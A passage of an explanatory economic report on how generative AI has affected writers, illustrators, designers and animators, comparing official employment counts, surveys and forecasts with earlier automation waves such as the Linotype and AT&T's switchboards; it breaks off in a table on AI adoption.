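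The number of months depends partly on when researchers stopped collecting data, so the true delay may have been shorter. It also depends on the starting point. The stock-image site made its announcement about half a year after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out, so the delay between the technology's release and the site's first losses was somewhat longer than the figure in the table.

The decline in writing work continued for at least three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The trend in image work is harder to follow because no study uses the same measure from 2022 to 2026. Graphic design's share of Upwork posts was almost the same in 2026 as in 2025, which suggests that it had nearly stopped shrinking relative to other work. Illustration was still losing share. None of the studies found that demand for writing or illustration had returned to its earlier level.

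## Do losses show in creative employment and pay as a whole?

Writers and illustrators lost work on online platforms within a year of the first good AI tools, but through 2024 such losses barely showed in American figures for whole creative occupations. Newer counts, however, show that American employers had 7.7% fewer graphic designers in May 2025 than a year earlier and 45% fewer animators than in May 2022, although a slump in film production probably explains most of the drop in animators. Many creative workers report in surveys that they have lost income to AI, but the surveys are poor evidence of how common this is.

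### Artists' earnings and hours through 2024

The broadest study of American artists is *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025), published in the Journal of Cultural Economics in 2026. Christos Makridis, of Arizona State University and Gallup, compared artistic occupations with different exposure to language models, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 1, music directors and composers score about 0.70, animators 0.54, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04, according to his article *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*. If language models had cut artists' pay, composers' pay should have fallen relative to dancers' after ChatGPT's release.

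By the end of 2024, there was little sign of losses in creative employment and pay as a whole. Makridis used a federal survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed, and a household survey that includes them. In both, earnings in the more exposed occupations roughly kept pace with the rest. Most estimates were near zero and some were slightly positive, but W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Makridis as saying that "the standard errors were high", so a modest loss is also possible. In some versions of the analysis, but not all, employment in exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023.

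Hours changed more clearly, with artists in exposed occupations working more from 2022 through 2024 in the household survey. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that AI may have led artists to produce more versions and experiment more before their pay caught up. Working longer for the same money means lower hourly pay. An artist who still earns $50,000 a year but works 2,100 hours instead of 2,000 goes from $25.00 an hour to $23.81. AI can't be the whole explanation, though, because hours were already up in 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year.

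The study could miss losses for two reasons. Its exposure scores measure what language models can do, so they may rank people who make pictures too low. It also compares artists with other artists, so it misses any harm that AI did to all of them equally. The pandemic, however, is a reason to doubt the one bad result for 2023. Dancers and actors lost much of their work during the pandemic, before ChatGPT, and their return to the stage could make employment growth in the more exposed occupations look weak by comparison.

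In Gallup's surveys, about one in four artists used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall. Artists used it mostly to generate ideas, write drafts and automate small tasks. Frequent users reported more job satisfaction and more burnout. Much of that pattern disappeared when Makridis followed the same people over time, so it probably reflects who adopts AI more than what AI does to them.

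### The latest official counts

The employer survey now covers May 2025, which is later than the study's data. Adobe's *The Economic State of Creative Professions* (2026) collects many of the new figures. The 2025 figure for photographers is again an estimate from Bureau of Labor Statistics data.

| Occupation | Employees at an earlier date | Employees in 2025 | Change | Median yearly pay, May 2025 |
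|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic designers | 214,260 (May 2024) | 197,830 | −8% | $62,960 |
| Film and video editors | 28,860 (May 2024) | 25,610 | −11% | $75,420 |
| Desktop publishers | 4,000 (May 2024) | 3,350 | −16% | $55,290 |
| Photographers | 53,630 (May 2023) | About 48,000 | −11% | $44,660 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 35,990 (May 2022) | 19,970 | −45% | $102,030 |

Graphic designers are the most informative group because there are enough of them for the survey to count accurately. An earlier Bureau of Labor Statistics count, apparently from May 2023, was 212,720, with a standard error of 0.7%. Employment was therefore nearly flat for a year and then fell by 16,430, far more than sampling error could explain.

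Figures that include the self-employed go back further. O*NET OnLine's *Arkansas Employment Trends* lists 270,900 graphic designers nationally in 2022, and the corresponding figure for 2024 is 265,900. If the number of self-employed designers held steady after 2024, the total in 2025 was about 8% lower than in 2022.

AI is a plausible cause of the drop, but nobody has shown that it was the main one. Hiring for office jobs was generally weak, and some employers may have given designers new titles, such as digital interface designer. One year is also too short to establish a trend.

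Median pay for graphic designers rose 2.7% over the same year, about as fast as prices. Median pay for film and video editors rose 6.3%, while more than a tenth of their jobs disappeared. According to Adobe's compilation, the median would rise in this way if the lowest-paid jobs went first, as they did in photo processing.

The Bureau doesn't count illustrators separately but groups them with painters and sculptors as fine artists. Employers had only 11,220 fine artists in May 2025. Their median pay fell from $60,560 to $55,490 in a year, but the sample is small, so chance could explain much of the change. Adjusted for inflation, fine artists' pay fell 12% over the decade from 2015, the largest drop among the nine creative occupations that Adobe covers. It peaked around 2021, before image generators were widely available.

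The figures for writers are even less informative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors* lists 140,300 jobs in 2025, 65% of them held by self-employed people. The median salary of $76,910 covers only the other 35%, roughly 49,000 people. That group probably excludes people who write web articles for small businesses, which is the kind of work that shrank most on Upwork.

### Official forecasts

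The Bureau of Labor Statistics has lowered its forecasts only slightly. It first projected that the number of graphic designers would grow by 3% between 2022 and 2032. The number instead fell 2% by 2024, and the Bureau then projected 2% growth by 2034. It earlier projected 4% growth for photographers and now projects a 1% decline. It expects the number of writers to stay about the same through 2035, with AI reducing demand and online media supporting it.

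These forecasts are weak evidence that AI will have little effect, because they are partly based on that assumption. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that forecasters start by assuming technology will advance at about its historical pace. They also research new technologies, but adjust the numbers only where they find convincing evidence. The Bureau acknowledges that AI may speed up technological progress. It correctly forecast a decline in photo processing, but the decline was much faster than it expected.

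### How studios use AI in animation and visual effects

Animation studios have so far used generative AI mainly for particular steps in production. The most detailed account is *AI and the creative industries* (Davies, Siddique and colleagues, 2025), a report from the London School of Economics' Growth Lab. Netflix funded the report and, as a major buyer of animation, would benefit from cheaper production.

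One of its examples is K&K Design, a studio in Nagoya, Japan. A 20-minute episode of traditional Japanese animation takes 3,000 to 4,000 drawings, many of them in-betweens. Animators there said AI had cut the time they needed for in-betweens from a week to four or five hours, though they still correct the results by hand. If a week means 40 hours, one person can now do as much of this work as at least eight people did before.

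That is an estimate of potential displacement. Instead of cutting staff, studios like K&K could use the time to shorten hours, make up for a shortage of artists or produce more episodes. Animators in Japan work close to 220 hours a month, and almost 40% of workers in the industry earn less than 200,000 yen (about $1,300) a month. Forecasters expect the number of animators to fall from about 6,000 to 5,600 by 2030.

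In visual effects, studios first used AI for rotoscoping, outlining a figure frame by frame to separate it from the background. A studio in Seoul has also used AI to make an actor look and sound younger in a Disney+ series. In games, Ubisoft worked with an AI company to create thousands of characters, far more than artists could have drawn by hand. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that this was traditionally concept artists' work, but argue that the developers' role shifted to art direction and quality control. Davies and colleagues don't say how many concept artists Ubisoft would otherwise have hired.

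Davies and colleagues conclude that AI mostly makes creative workers more productive, and they advise governments to be cautious about new regulation. Their examples are good evidence of what studios are trying, but most come from companies describing their own successes. The report also says that both pay and employment in film have risen as visual effects technology has improved. This may be true over several decades, but recent American job counts suggest that employment has fallen.

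Union contracts restrict how studios use AI more than they protect jobs. After a long strike in 2023, Hollywood's writers won a rule that studios can't require them to use AI. The Animation Guild's 2024 contract provides for notice and consultation when artists have to use generative AI, but unlike the 1974 contract for New York's newspaper printers, it doesn't guarantee anyone's job.

### Why the number of American animators fell

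The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022* counts 35,990 special effects artists and animators on payrolls. Three years later there were 19,970, a rate of decline that would halve the number of jobs in about three and a half years. The 2022 count has a standard error of 9.5%, so the true number could have been as low as 29,000. Even from that lower figure, almost a third of the jobs would have disappeared.

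Most of this drop probably had little to do with AI. Trade Colleges reproduces an official count of 21,280, probably for May 2024, which suggests that over 90% of the drop had already happened by then. AI video was still too poor for most professional work at that point. Hollywood's writers and actors had been on strike for much of 2023, and streaming services were ordering fewer shows after a boom.

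The losses were also concentrated in film. Film and video companies employed 16,700 animators in May 2022. The shares in the Bureau's current handbook chapter, *Special Effects Artists and Animators*, imply about 5,200 in 2025, so film accounts for roughly 70% of the total loss. Employment at software publishers, which include many game companies, fell less, from 4,990 to about 3,600. Davies and colleagues report that employment in the American games industry rose by 28,000 between 2019 and 2021, and that game companies laid off more than 25,000 people in 2023 and 2024.

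AI may have had more effect on the latest figures. The number of animators, including the self-employed, fell 9%, from 57,100 in 2024 to 51,900 in 2025. Median pay for employees rose only 3% from May 2022 to May 2025, while consumer prices rose about 10%.

The Bureau's forecasters didn't expect any of this. CareerFitter's *Special Effects Artist or Animator* reproduces the forecast made in 2023, and the careers site myFuture's *Special Effects Artists and Animators* has the one made in 2024:

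| Forecast period | Projected change in jobs | Expected openings per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2032 | +8% | 9,400 |
| 2023–2033 | +4% | 6,700 |
| 2024–2034 | +2% | 5,000 |
| 2025–2035 | 0% | 4,200 |

Most openings come from people leaving the occupation, so openings fell by more than half mainly because there were fewer animators to replace. Each forecast started from the level reached after the latest decline and assumed that the decline was over. That assumption could be correct this time if film production recovers, as hand-drawn animators' pay briefly did in 2008. According to the current forecast, AI may reduce demand by speeding up some of the work.

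### What surveys of creative workers can show

Surveys can reach freelancers whom the employer survey leaves out. The largest, an online survey by the Freelance League of Japan, collected 24,991 responses. Amber V reports in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI "a serious threat"* that 54% of respondents were illustrators, 15% were comic artists and 2% were animators. About 89% considered AI a serious threat to their livelihood, but only about 12% said it had already reduced their income.

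The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* breaks down the 12%. Over the previous year, 9.3% of respondents lost between a tenth and half of their income, and 2.7% lost more than half. If all respondents earned similar amounts, the group's average loss would be between 2% and 7%, before counting any income gains from AI. Those who lost income said clients demanded shorter deadlines and lower fees, often while requiring them to use AI.

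A large sample doesn't make these percentages reliable, because people chose whether to answer. Suppose 5% of illustrators have lost income to AI and are three times as likely as the others to fill in a survey about it. Almost 14% of respondents will then have lost income, whether 1,000 people respond or 25,000. The bias can also go the other way, since someone who has given up illustration may never see the survey.

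The poll does establish a minimum of about 3,000 people who reported that AI had reduced their income, because people who didn't respond can't have inflated that count. The poll is also good evidence of how the losses happen, since respondents described what their clients asked for.

PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports on a British survey by the Association of Photographers, which about 600 of some 3,000 members answered. The share of all members who had lost work could be anywhere from 12% to 92%, depending on how many of the others had lost work.

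The same photographers reported that their income rose 10% in a year. Both can be true because a photographer who loses one small job to AI counts as having lost work but can make up the income with other clients. Asking about lost work is therefore a poor way to measure changes in income. The reported rise may also partly reflect photographers leaving the association when their businesses failed.

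British creative workers surveyed for QM Centre for Creative Collaboration's *Key Findings* also expected worse effects from AI in the future than they had seen so far. Freelancers and the self-employed reported more harm than others did.

Organizations that represent artists have a stake in these results, as technology companies do. For example, the Association of Illustrators and four other British groups used evidence from over 10,000 creators in a report calling for urgent action on AI and creators' rights, according to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*. The answers may still be accurate, but members who feel harmed have more reason to respond to a campaign.

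### Are employers advertising more creative jobs?

Adobe, which sells design software with built-in generative AI, is much more optimistic. Its *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that American job postings for creative professionals rose 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, from about 10,500 to 11,300. It describes the change as redistribution of creative work, not replacement of workers.

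The 8% figure can't support that conclusion, because Adobe changed its source between the two counts. The September postings came from the job sites Indeed, Behance and Dribbble. After Indeed changed its policy, Adobe took the April postings from the data company Revelio Labs. A different mix of websites could easily change the total by 8%. September and April are also different hiring seasons, and a posting doesn't always lead to a hire. The official counts in Adobe's other report from the same month show that the number of graphic designers and video editors on payrolls had fallen, although they cover the year before.

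Adobe also found that the share of postings asking for AI skills rose from 10% to 15%, though the change of source affects this comparison too. It doesn't affect comparisons within the April data, in which 18% of postings from medium-sized and large companies required AI skills, compared with 8% from small businesses. The postings that required AI skills were mostly for existing jobs, such as graphic designer, video editor and animator. Anyone who loses such a job may find that the next one requires skills they don't have, as film strippers did in the 1990s.

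Adobe's survey of 1,433 people in the United States and Britain suggests which skills are losing value. Among American photography professionals, 58% made substantial use of AI to remove distracting backgrounds, 50% to combine images and 45% to retouch color. Only 8% used it that much to set up cameras and lights. AI saves time for photographers who also retouch, but people who only retouch other people's pictures may lose their main source of income.

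Some findings are more credible because they don't help Adobe sell software. Several creative workers said they were making fewer social media posts because clients now produced their own with AI. Although about 85% of the professionals surveyed were positive about AI overall, 46% of the Americans considered it a threat to their profession.

### How platform losses and steady national figures fit together

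Freelance sites handle only a small part of the work in most creative occupations. If a tenth of graphic design work went through these sites and job posts there fell by 17%, total demand would fall by 1.7%. A national survey could easily miss a change that small, even though the 17% fall would be serious for people who depend on the sites.

Freelancers who lose work often still count as employed in official statistics. Suppose an illustrator completes 40 commissions a year at $1,000 each, then loses ten of them to AI and cuts her price by 10% to keep the rest. Her income falls from $40,000 to $27,000, but she is still counted as employed. The Bureau's pay figures leave her out, and the household survey combines her income with that of painters and sculptors.

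Poor counting of the self-employed only partly explains why losses don't show in the totals. Makridis used the household survey because of this problem and still found no clear drop in earnings through 2024. If most freelance artists had lost a third of their income, as the illustrator in this example did, some of that loss should have shown up. More likely, large losses had reached only a minority by then, mainly people who sold simple, inexpensive work.

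Companies can reduce staff slowly without dismissing anyone, which delays the effect on national employment. The Bureau expects about 20,000 openings a year for graphic designers, almost all to replace people who leave the occupation. Those openings equal about 7% of all designers, so employers could shrink the occupation by that much in a year just by not replacing people. Employment actually fell 7.7% in the year to May 2025, and employers certainly hired some new designers, so layoffs, extra departures or new job titles must also have contributed.

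When employers hire less, people trying to enter the field lose most, and counts of employed designers don't include them. There may be many of them. From an online survey with only 300 American respondents, Adobe estimates that about 12 million Americans are training for creative work, most of whom currently do something else. That estimate is probably much too high, but even a small fraction of it would far exceed the 20,000 openings a year in graphic design.

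## Why might AI displace workers faster, and what could slow it?

American employers were cutting some creative jobs by 2025, but even people who expect AI to displace workers quickly did not think it was doing so on a large scale yet. Their argument is mainly about the next few years. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Peter McCrory, who runs economic research at Amodei's company, as writing that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market."

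Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In November 2026 he was still warning of losses within five years (Puri, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*). If the five-year period restarts with each warning, nobody can tell when the forecast has failed.

If jobs halved in five years, the slow end of Amodei's range, they would disappear slightly more slowly than jobs at photofinishing firms did after 2000, which halved in 4.3 years. *What happens to jobs if AI gets very good, very fast?* (Jassem, 2026) describes Anthropic research on how sharply losses could rise, with AI eliminating one in five white-collar jobs in four years. At that rate, white-collar employment would take about 12 years to halve, longer than employment of prepress technicians took. Individual occupations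 have shrunk this fast before, but never so many at once.

### Rapid improvement

Amodei expects a painful transition partly because AI improves faster than people can adapt. He writes that in two years, models went from struggling to complete a line of code to writing almost all the code for some engineers at Anthropic. He doesn't claim that speed alone would stop the labor market from eventually recovering.

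The price of AI is also falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that got 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. By their estimates, the price of DNA sequencing fell a quarter as fast, and the price of computing power fell a sixth as fast.

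The 13-fold figure is an average. The price of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Other estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Some of the fall may come from AI companies selling at a loss, as a reader commented under Roodman and Bye's article.

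These numbers are a poor guide to creative work. The five tests behind the estimate cover math, science and games of skill (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). Image generators were also cheap from the start. NovelAI cost as little as $10 a month in 2022, far less than a month of an illustrator's time, so further price cuts give clients little extra reason to switch. Cheaper AI matters more for long jobs that require a model to work through many steps, because the computing bill for those can still be large.

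Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. But some forecasts overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, their scenario of very rapid development, and later raised the figure to about 75%.

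### Many occupations at once

AI could displace workers faster overall by affecting many occupations at once, even if each one shrinks at an ordinary pace. The United States had 57,000 full-time prepress technicians in 2000, and an occupation of that size loses about 4,000 jobs in a year if it shrinks by 7%. At the same rate, a group of office occupations with 20 million workers would lose 1.4 million.

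Eloundou and colleagues estimated that AI could help with some tasks in most jobs, but people use it for only a small part of their work. Todd estimates that 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected.

Amodei also thinks AI is moving from lower to higher levels of ability within each kind of work, from mediocre coder to very strong coder, for example. If so, it threatens less able workers in every field, and retraining for another won't help them much. The evidence from creative work is mixed. Weaker artists seem to have left the stock-image site first, but on Upwork the freelancers with the best records lost more than others.

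### Copies instead of machines

The Linotype's makers never built more than 1,076 machines in a year, and each machine cost about $3,000 and needed an operator. An AI company, by contrast, can offer a new model to all its customers on the day of release. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could soon be running. This estimate is an upper bound and assumes the agents run on cheap models.

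This removes one cause of delay, but an agent can displace someone only if a customer trusts it with work that a person would otherwise have done. The estimate of 2 billion is also closer to potential displacement than to actual displacement. Software was already cheap to copy before generative AI. Any printing customer could buy PageMaker after 1985, yet prepress employment fell fastest about 25 years later.

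### Fewer jobs to move to

When one occupation shrinks, its workers can often move to a similar one. Amodei points out that entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities. A graduate who can't find work in one of these fields could normally try the others, but AI may disrupt all three at once. It might also be good at whatever new jobs appear. In that case, the experience of the young women who became typists after AT&T automated its switchboards would be a poor precedent.

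Amodei considers where displaced workers might go. Physical work may be safe for a while, but he expects AI to speed up the development of robots. Some customers will prefer a person, but he doubts that this preference can create enough jobs for nearly everyone. People could also specialize in the work where AI's advantage is smallest, even if AI is better at everything. But he argues that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even small costs of dealing with them could make them not worth hiring, or leave them with very low wages.

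Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, are less pessimistic about the number of alternative jobs, but their model predicts that AI will shift demand toward occupations that require less education and pay less, which would hurt well-paid office workers. A displaced designer might therefore find work fairly soon but still be permanently worse off.

### Why better AI doesn't set the pace by itself

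Most of the forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Models can evidently improve much faster than expected for 18 months without a matching jump in job losses, though the losses may just come later.

One reason for the gap is a rule from computer science called Amdahl's law, which Amodei cited in May 2026, according to Fortune. It holds that the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. Suppose a designer spends ten hours on a logo, six of them drawing and four talking to the client and making revisions:

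| Drawing becomes | Hours per logo | Logos per designer, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 10 | 1.0 |
| 10 times faster | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 times faster | 4.06 | 2.5 |

The second tenfold improvement in drawing speed barely raises output per designer, because drawing already takes so little time. Output would rise sharply again only if AI also took over the conversations and revisions, which depends on the client as well as the model.

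### What employers have to change first

At Harvard in September 2026, McCrory said the range of tasks models can complete on their own doubles every four to seven months. But large companies often can't use AI well until they reorganize. A model needs a company's own information, which is often spread across separate systems with restricted access. Companies have to pay for reorganizing and for failed experiments before they gain anything, according to Zhao in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, a Chinese news report on the event. McCrory also said AI still looked more like a tool that makes skilled people more productive than a replacement for them.

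Someone also has to check the output, so reducing AI's errors can cut costs more than making it cheaper. Suppose a copywriter charges $200 for an article. AI can draft it for 10 cents, but an editor needs an hour and a half at $50 an hour to correct it, so the total is $75.10. Making the AI 13 times cheaper would save 9 cents, while making it reliable enough to need only half an hour of checking would save $50.

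Liability can keep AI out of a market even when its work is good enough. A publisher needs to know who pays if a generated picture infringes someone's copyright. The stock-image site in Goldberg and Lam's study kept its ban on AI images of real brands because of copyright.

Workers can also slow automation by bargaining. New York's newspaper printers held it off for years and then won job guarantees, but few creative workers today have contracts that strong. Freelancers have even less protection, which is consistent with the early losses on freelance sites.

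### Why AT&T took so long

AT&T had almost everything a company could need to automate, including capital, experienced managers and its own equipment factory. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied why it still took most of a century to replace its switchboard operators:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Almon Strowger, an undertaker, invents a mechanical switch |
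| Early 1900s | AT&T's trials of automatic equipment bring no real savings or better service |
| 1917 | AT&T advises its local companies to automate in large cities |
| 1919 | The first AT&T dial telephones go into service, in Norfolk, Virginia |
| 1930 | Dial service reaches 32% of the AT&T system |
| 1940 | Dial service reaches 60% |
| 1978 | AT&T automates its last exchange, on an island off California |

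The shortcomings of the early machines explain only part of the delay. Operators also timed calls, wrote out billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number, so AT&T needed other ways to do these things when a machine connected the call. It had to replace telephones and directories and sometimes put up new buildings. Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, so AT&T put letters on the dial to let them spell the start of the name. It also had to teach the public to dial, partly through newspapers, radio and announcements before films. Regulators had to approve any change in prices.

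Even after AT&T solved these problems, automation was profitable only in large markets. A town with 450 telephones has about 100,000 possible connections between two callers, while a city with 45,000 has about a billion. Connecting calls by hand therefore became much harder as a city grew, so machines saved the most money in large cities. AT&T automated smaller places gradually, as the equipment improved and the towns grew. The Depression and the Second World War slowed automation, but not for long enough to explain decades of delay.

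Generative AI requires far fewer changes of this kind when it replaces a self-contained piece of work. A magazine can use a generated picture in place of a stock photograph without changing the rest of the page. Feigenbaum and Gross note that other technologies that fitted easily into existing work, such as hybrid seed corn, spread quickly. An animation studio must rearrange more, because changing how it makes one drawing affects everyone who handles the scene afterwards.

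### Could AI do the reorganizing?

Amodei agrees that some companies will take years to adopt AI, and says his range of one to five years already allows for this. He doubts the delay will last, because startups can help older companies connect AI to their systems. If that fails, the startups can take those companies' customers while employing far fewer people.

AI might displace workers faster than automation did at AT&T because it can help with its own adoption. AT&T had to change equipment in exchanges and homes across the country, but much of the work of reorganizing an office is writing software, moving data and drafting instructions, all of which AI can already help with. AT&T was also a regulated monopoly for most of the period, so it was in little danger of losing customers to a more automated rival. Creative businesses don't have that protection. iStockphoto undercut traditional picture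 agencies without waiting for them to change, and desktop publishing let customers bypass typesetting shops.

New companies take time to win a market. Hollywood took eight or nine years after *Toy Story* to move its features from hand-drawn to computer animation, although audiences clearly preferred the new films. AI can write a contract that says who is liable for a mistake, but the other side still has to agree to it. AI could shorten the remaining delay a great deal if most of it comes from bad software and scattered data, but would help much less if it comes from trust, law and bargaining.

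### Most of a job's tasks, or only a few?

Liu and colleagues found that an occupation's prospects depend on how new technology is spread across its tasks. They used a language model to list the tasks of each American census occupation in every decade from 1850, then compared the lists with the text of patents. They counted a task as exposed to a patent if the two descriptions were unusually similar. For each occupation, they calculated the average exposure of its tasks and the variance, which measures how concentrated the exposure is in a few tasks.

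A simplified version shows the difference. Give each task in a ten-task job a score from 0, if technology can't help with it, to 1, if technology does it completely:

| What technology does | Average exposure | Concentration (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of every task | 0.3 | 0 |
| All of 3 tasks | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| All of 5 tasks | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All of 8 tasks | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| All 10 tasks | 1.0 | 0 |

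The first two jobs have the same average exposure, but a worker who loses three whole tasks can spend the time saved on the other seven and become more productive. In the historical data, occupations with average exposure one standard deviation higher had 11 to 13 percentage points less employment growth over the next decade. Among occupations with the same average exposure, those with exposure one standard deviation more concentrated had 6 to 7 points more growth. The results were similar when the researchers used only the part of invention that earlier breakthroughs in other fields could predict, so the results probably don't just reflect inventors choosing to automate certain jobs.

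These effects are real, but growth over a decade typically varied between occupations by about 75 points, and most of that variation had other causes. The pattern is also weak between 1880 and 1920, when the Linotype spread, perhaps because census job titles were unreliable and markets were growing quickly. The estimated harm from average exposure kept rising for about 50 years before leveling off, which suggests that technologies kept displacing people long after they were invented.

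Generative AI resembles both cases. A freelancer who writes short product descriptions may do little that AI can't, so her position is much like a telephone operator's. A photographer who uses AI to remove backgrounds still has to find clients and take the pictures. AI mostly affects a few of her tasks, and it may raise demand for her work.

A job can also move from one case to the other as AI improves. Amodei argues that AI companies find their models' weaknesses and train the next model to fix them, often within months, as they did when image generators drew hands with too many fingers. In the table, concentration helps most when AI does half the tasks, and the benefit disappears when AI does all of them. A photographer who gains from AI this year could therefore lose work a few years later, even if clients and employers behave as they do now.

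Liu and colleagues expect AI to reduce demand for clerical and technical workers, relative to middle-wage occupations, by only 0.85% a year over the next decade. The total decline of about 8% is slightly more than prepress technicians lost in an average year. But they assume that about a third of tasks are exposed to AI and that its price falls 14% a year, or 78% over the decade. At the rate Roodman and Bye estimate, prices fall that far in about seven months. The projection could therefore be much too low, unless checking and reorganizing matter more than the price of AI. It also covers only shifts between occupations, so it doesn't predict total employment.

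### How long can rising demand make up for losses?

Amodei accepts that demand can protect jobs for a time. When machines do 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. He gives the example of farming, where machines at first made each farmer more productive and may even have increased the number of farmers. Farm employment collapsed only once machines did almost all the work.

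Growing demand protects jobs less as the human share of the work shrinks. If the time an illustrator spends on each picture falls to a tenth, customers must buy ten times as many pictures to keep all illustrators employed, and a hundred times as many if it falls to a hundredth. The newspaper in Kjaer's example only tripled its pages in 30 years. If AI makes the whole picture, extra sales create no work for illustrators, as on the stock-image site.

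People who expect growing demand to offset job losses can reply that customers also buy new kinds of products, not just more of the same. Computer animation created jobs that hand-drawn films had never needed, such as lighting scenes and moving digital feathers. Cheap generated video could likewise lead to new kinds of entertainment that require human workers.

New demand also takes time to create jobs, and Fortune notes that it may come too late for people who have already lost their work. Newspapers that installed Linotypes around 1895 took about five years to employ as many printers as before. During those years, compositors could still lay out advertisements, which the Linotype couldn't do. If the machine had improved as quickly as AI does, compositors might have lost that work too before employment recovered.

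## Is generative AI faster when all the cases are timed alike?

Most arguments that AI will displace workers unusually fast are about the next few years, so nobody can test them yet. But generative AI already has a four-year record, which we can compare with the earlier waves if we time each one between the same two kinds of events.

### Five waves in one table

The table follows the four intervals from invention to resettlement, except that it measures the time to losses from when the product goes on sale, because in several waves people lost work before most employers had adopted it. A dagger (†) marks weak evidence, such as a rough starting date, a single company or one year of data.

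| Wave | Technique to usable product | Product to majority adoption | Product to first clear losses | Loss to resettlement | Half-life or largest fall | Pay | Where the skills went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | 4 years from first newspaper use; 50 from the first keyboard machines | 10 years or less | 5 years or less | About 5 years for total jobs†; no data on people | −36% in New York offices; about −65% in Melbourne† | Up about 24% an hour for operators | Hand compositors moved to the keyboard; older specialists dropped out |
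| Computer typesetting and desktop publishing | No data | More than 10 years† | No clear start; fastest fall 25 years after PageMaker | Until retirement for New York's guaranteed printers; otherwise no data | 9.5 years (prepress) | Down after inflation in printing as a whole | To writers, editors and designers |
| Digital photography | About 20 years† | No data | About 4 years† | No data | 4.3 years (photofinishing firms) | Level with prices for staff photographers; no data on the self-employed | Printing to customers, editing to photographers |
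| Digital animation | 10 to 15 years (coloring)† | 8 or 9 years (features); about 15 (coloring) | About 6 years | No data | 2.5 to 3 years at Disney, after a boom† | Down 35% for hand-drawn animators, 4% for computer animators | Acting and timing carried over; precise drawing lost its value |
| Generative AI | About 5 years† | Not reached among firms; about 4 years among workers† | 6 to 10 months on freelance sites; 2 to 3 years for employed designers† | Too early | −20% to −50% in freelance demand for writing and translation; −7.7% in employed designers† | Level with prices for employed designers; lower offers on freelance sites† | Toward video, AI projects and programming on freelance sites† |

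The table leaves out the 45% fall in American animators' payroll jobs since 2022, because a slump in film production probably explains most of it.

The time from technique to product depends heavily on when the count starts. Generative AI took about five years counting from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Linotype took four years from its first use at a newspaper to the improved model of 1890, but inventors had been building typesetting machines with keyboards since 1840. The end of the interval is also uncertain. Image generators could produce a cheap illustration in 2022, while AI video was still too poor for most professional work two years later. This column is therefore weak evidence about speed. It also covers a period when workers have not yet lost anything, because there is no product to replace them.

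### Trying AI and depending on it

Surveys of workers and surveys of firms give very different estimates of adoption. The share of American workers who use generative AI for their job rose from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly survey series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. It grew by ten percentage points in the last year. At that pace, it would pass 50% around the end of 2026, four years after ChatGPT came out.

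Far fewer firms use AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used it from December 2025 to early May 2026. Small firms, which use AI less, lower this figure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025, but that these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

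Firms expected the share using AI to rise from 18% to 22% within six months. At that pace, eight points a year, half of them would use AI by about the end of 2029, seven years after ChatGPT. This is only a rough guide, because adoption rarely follows a straight line. Earlier figures don't help much in estimating the trend either, because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, from whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services to whether it used AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption had grown by 68% in a year before the change.

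Neither kind of survey measures dependence. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish one email a month can truthfully answer that they use AI for their job. A newspaper with Linotypes, by contrast, relied on them to fill its columns every day. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives figures that come closer to measuring dependence:

| American workers, second quarter of 2026 | Share |
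|---|---|
| Use generative AI for their job | 45.2% of workers |
| Used it for work in the past week | 39.2% of workers |
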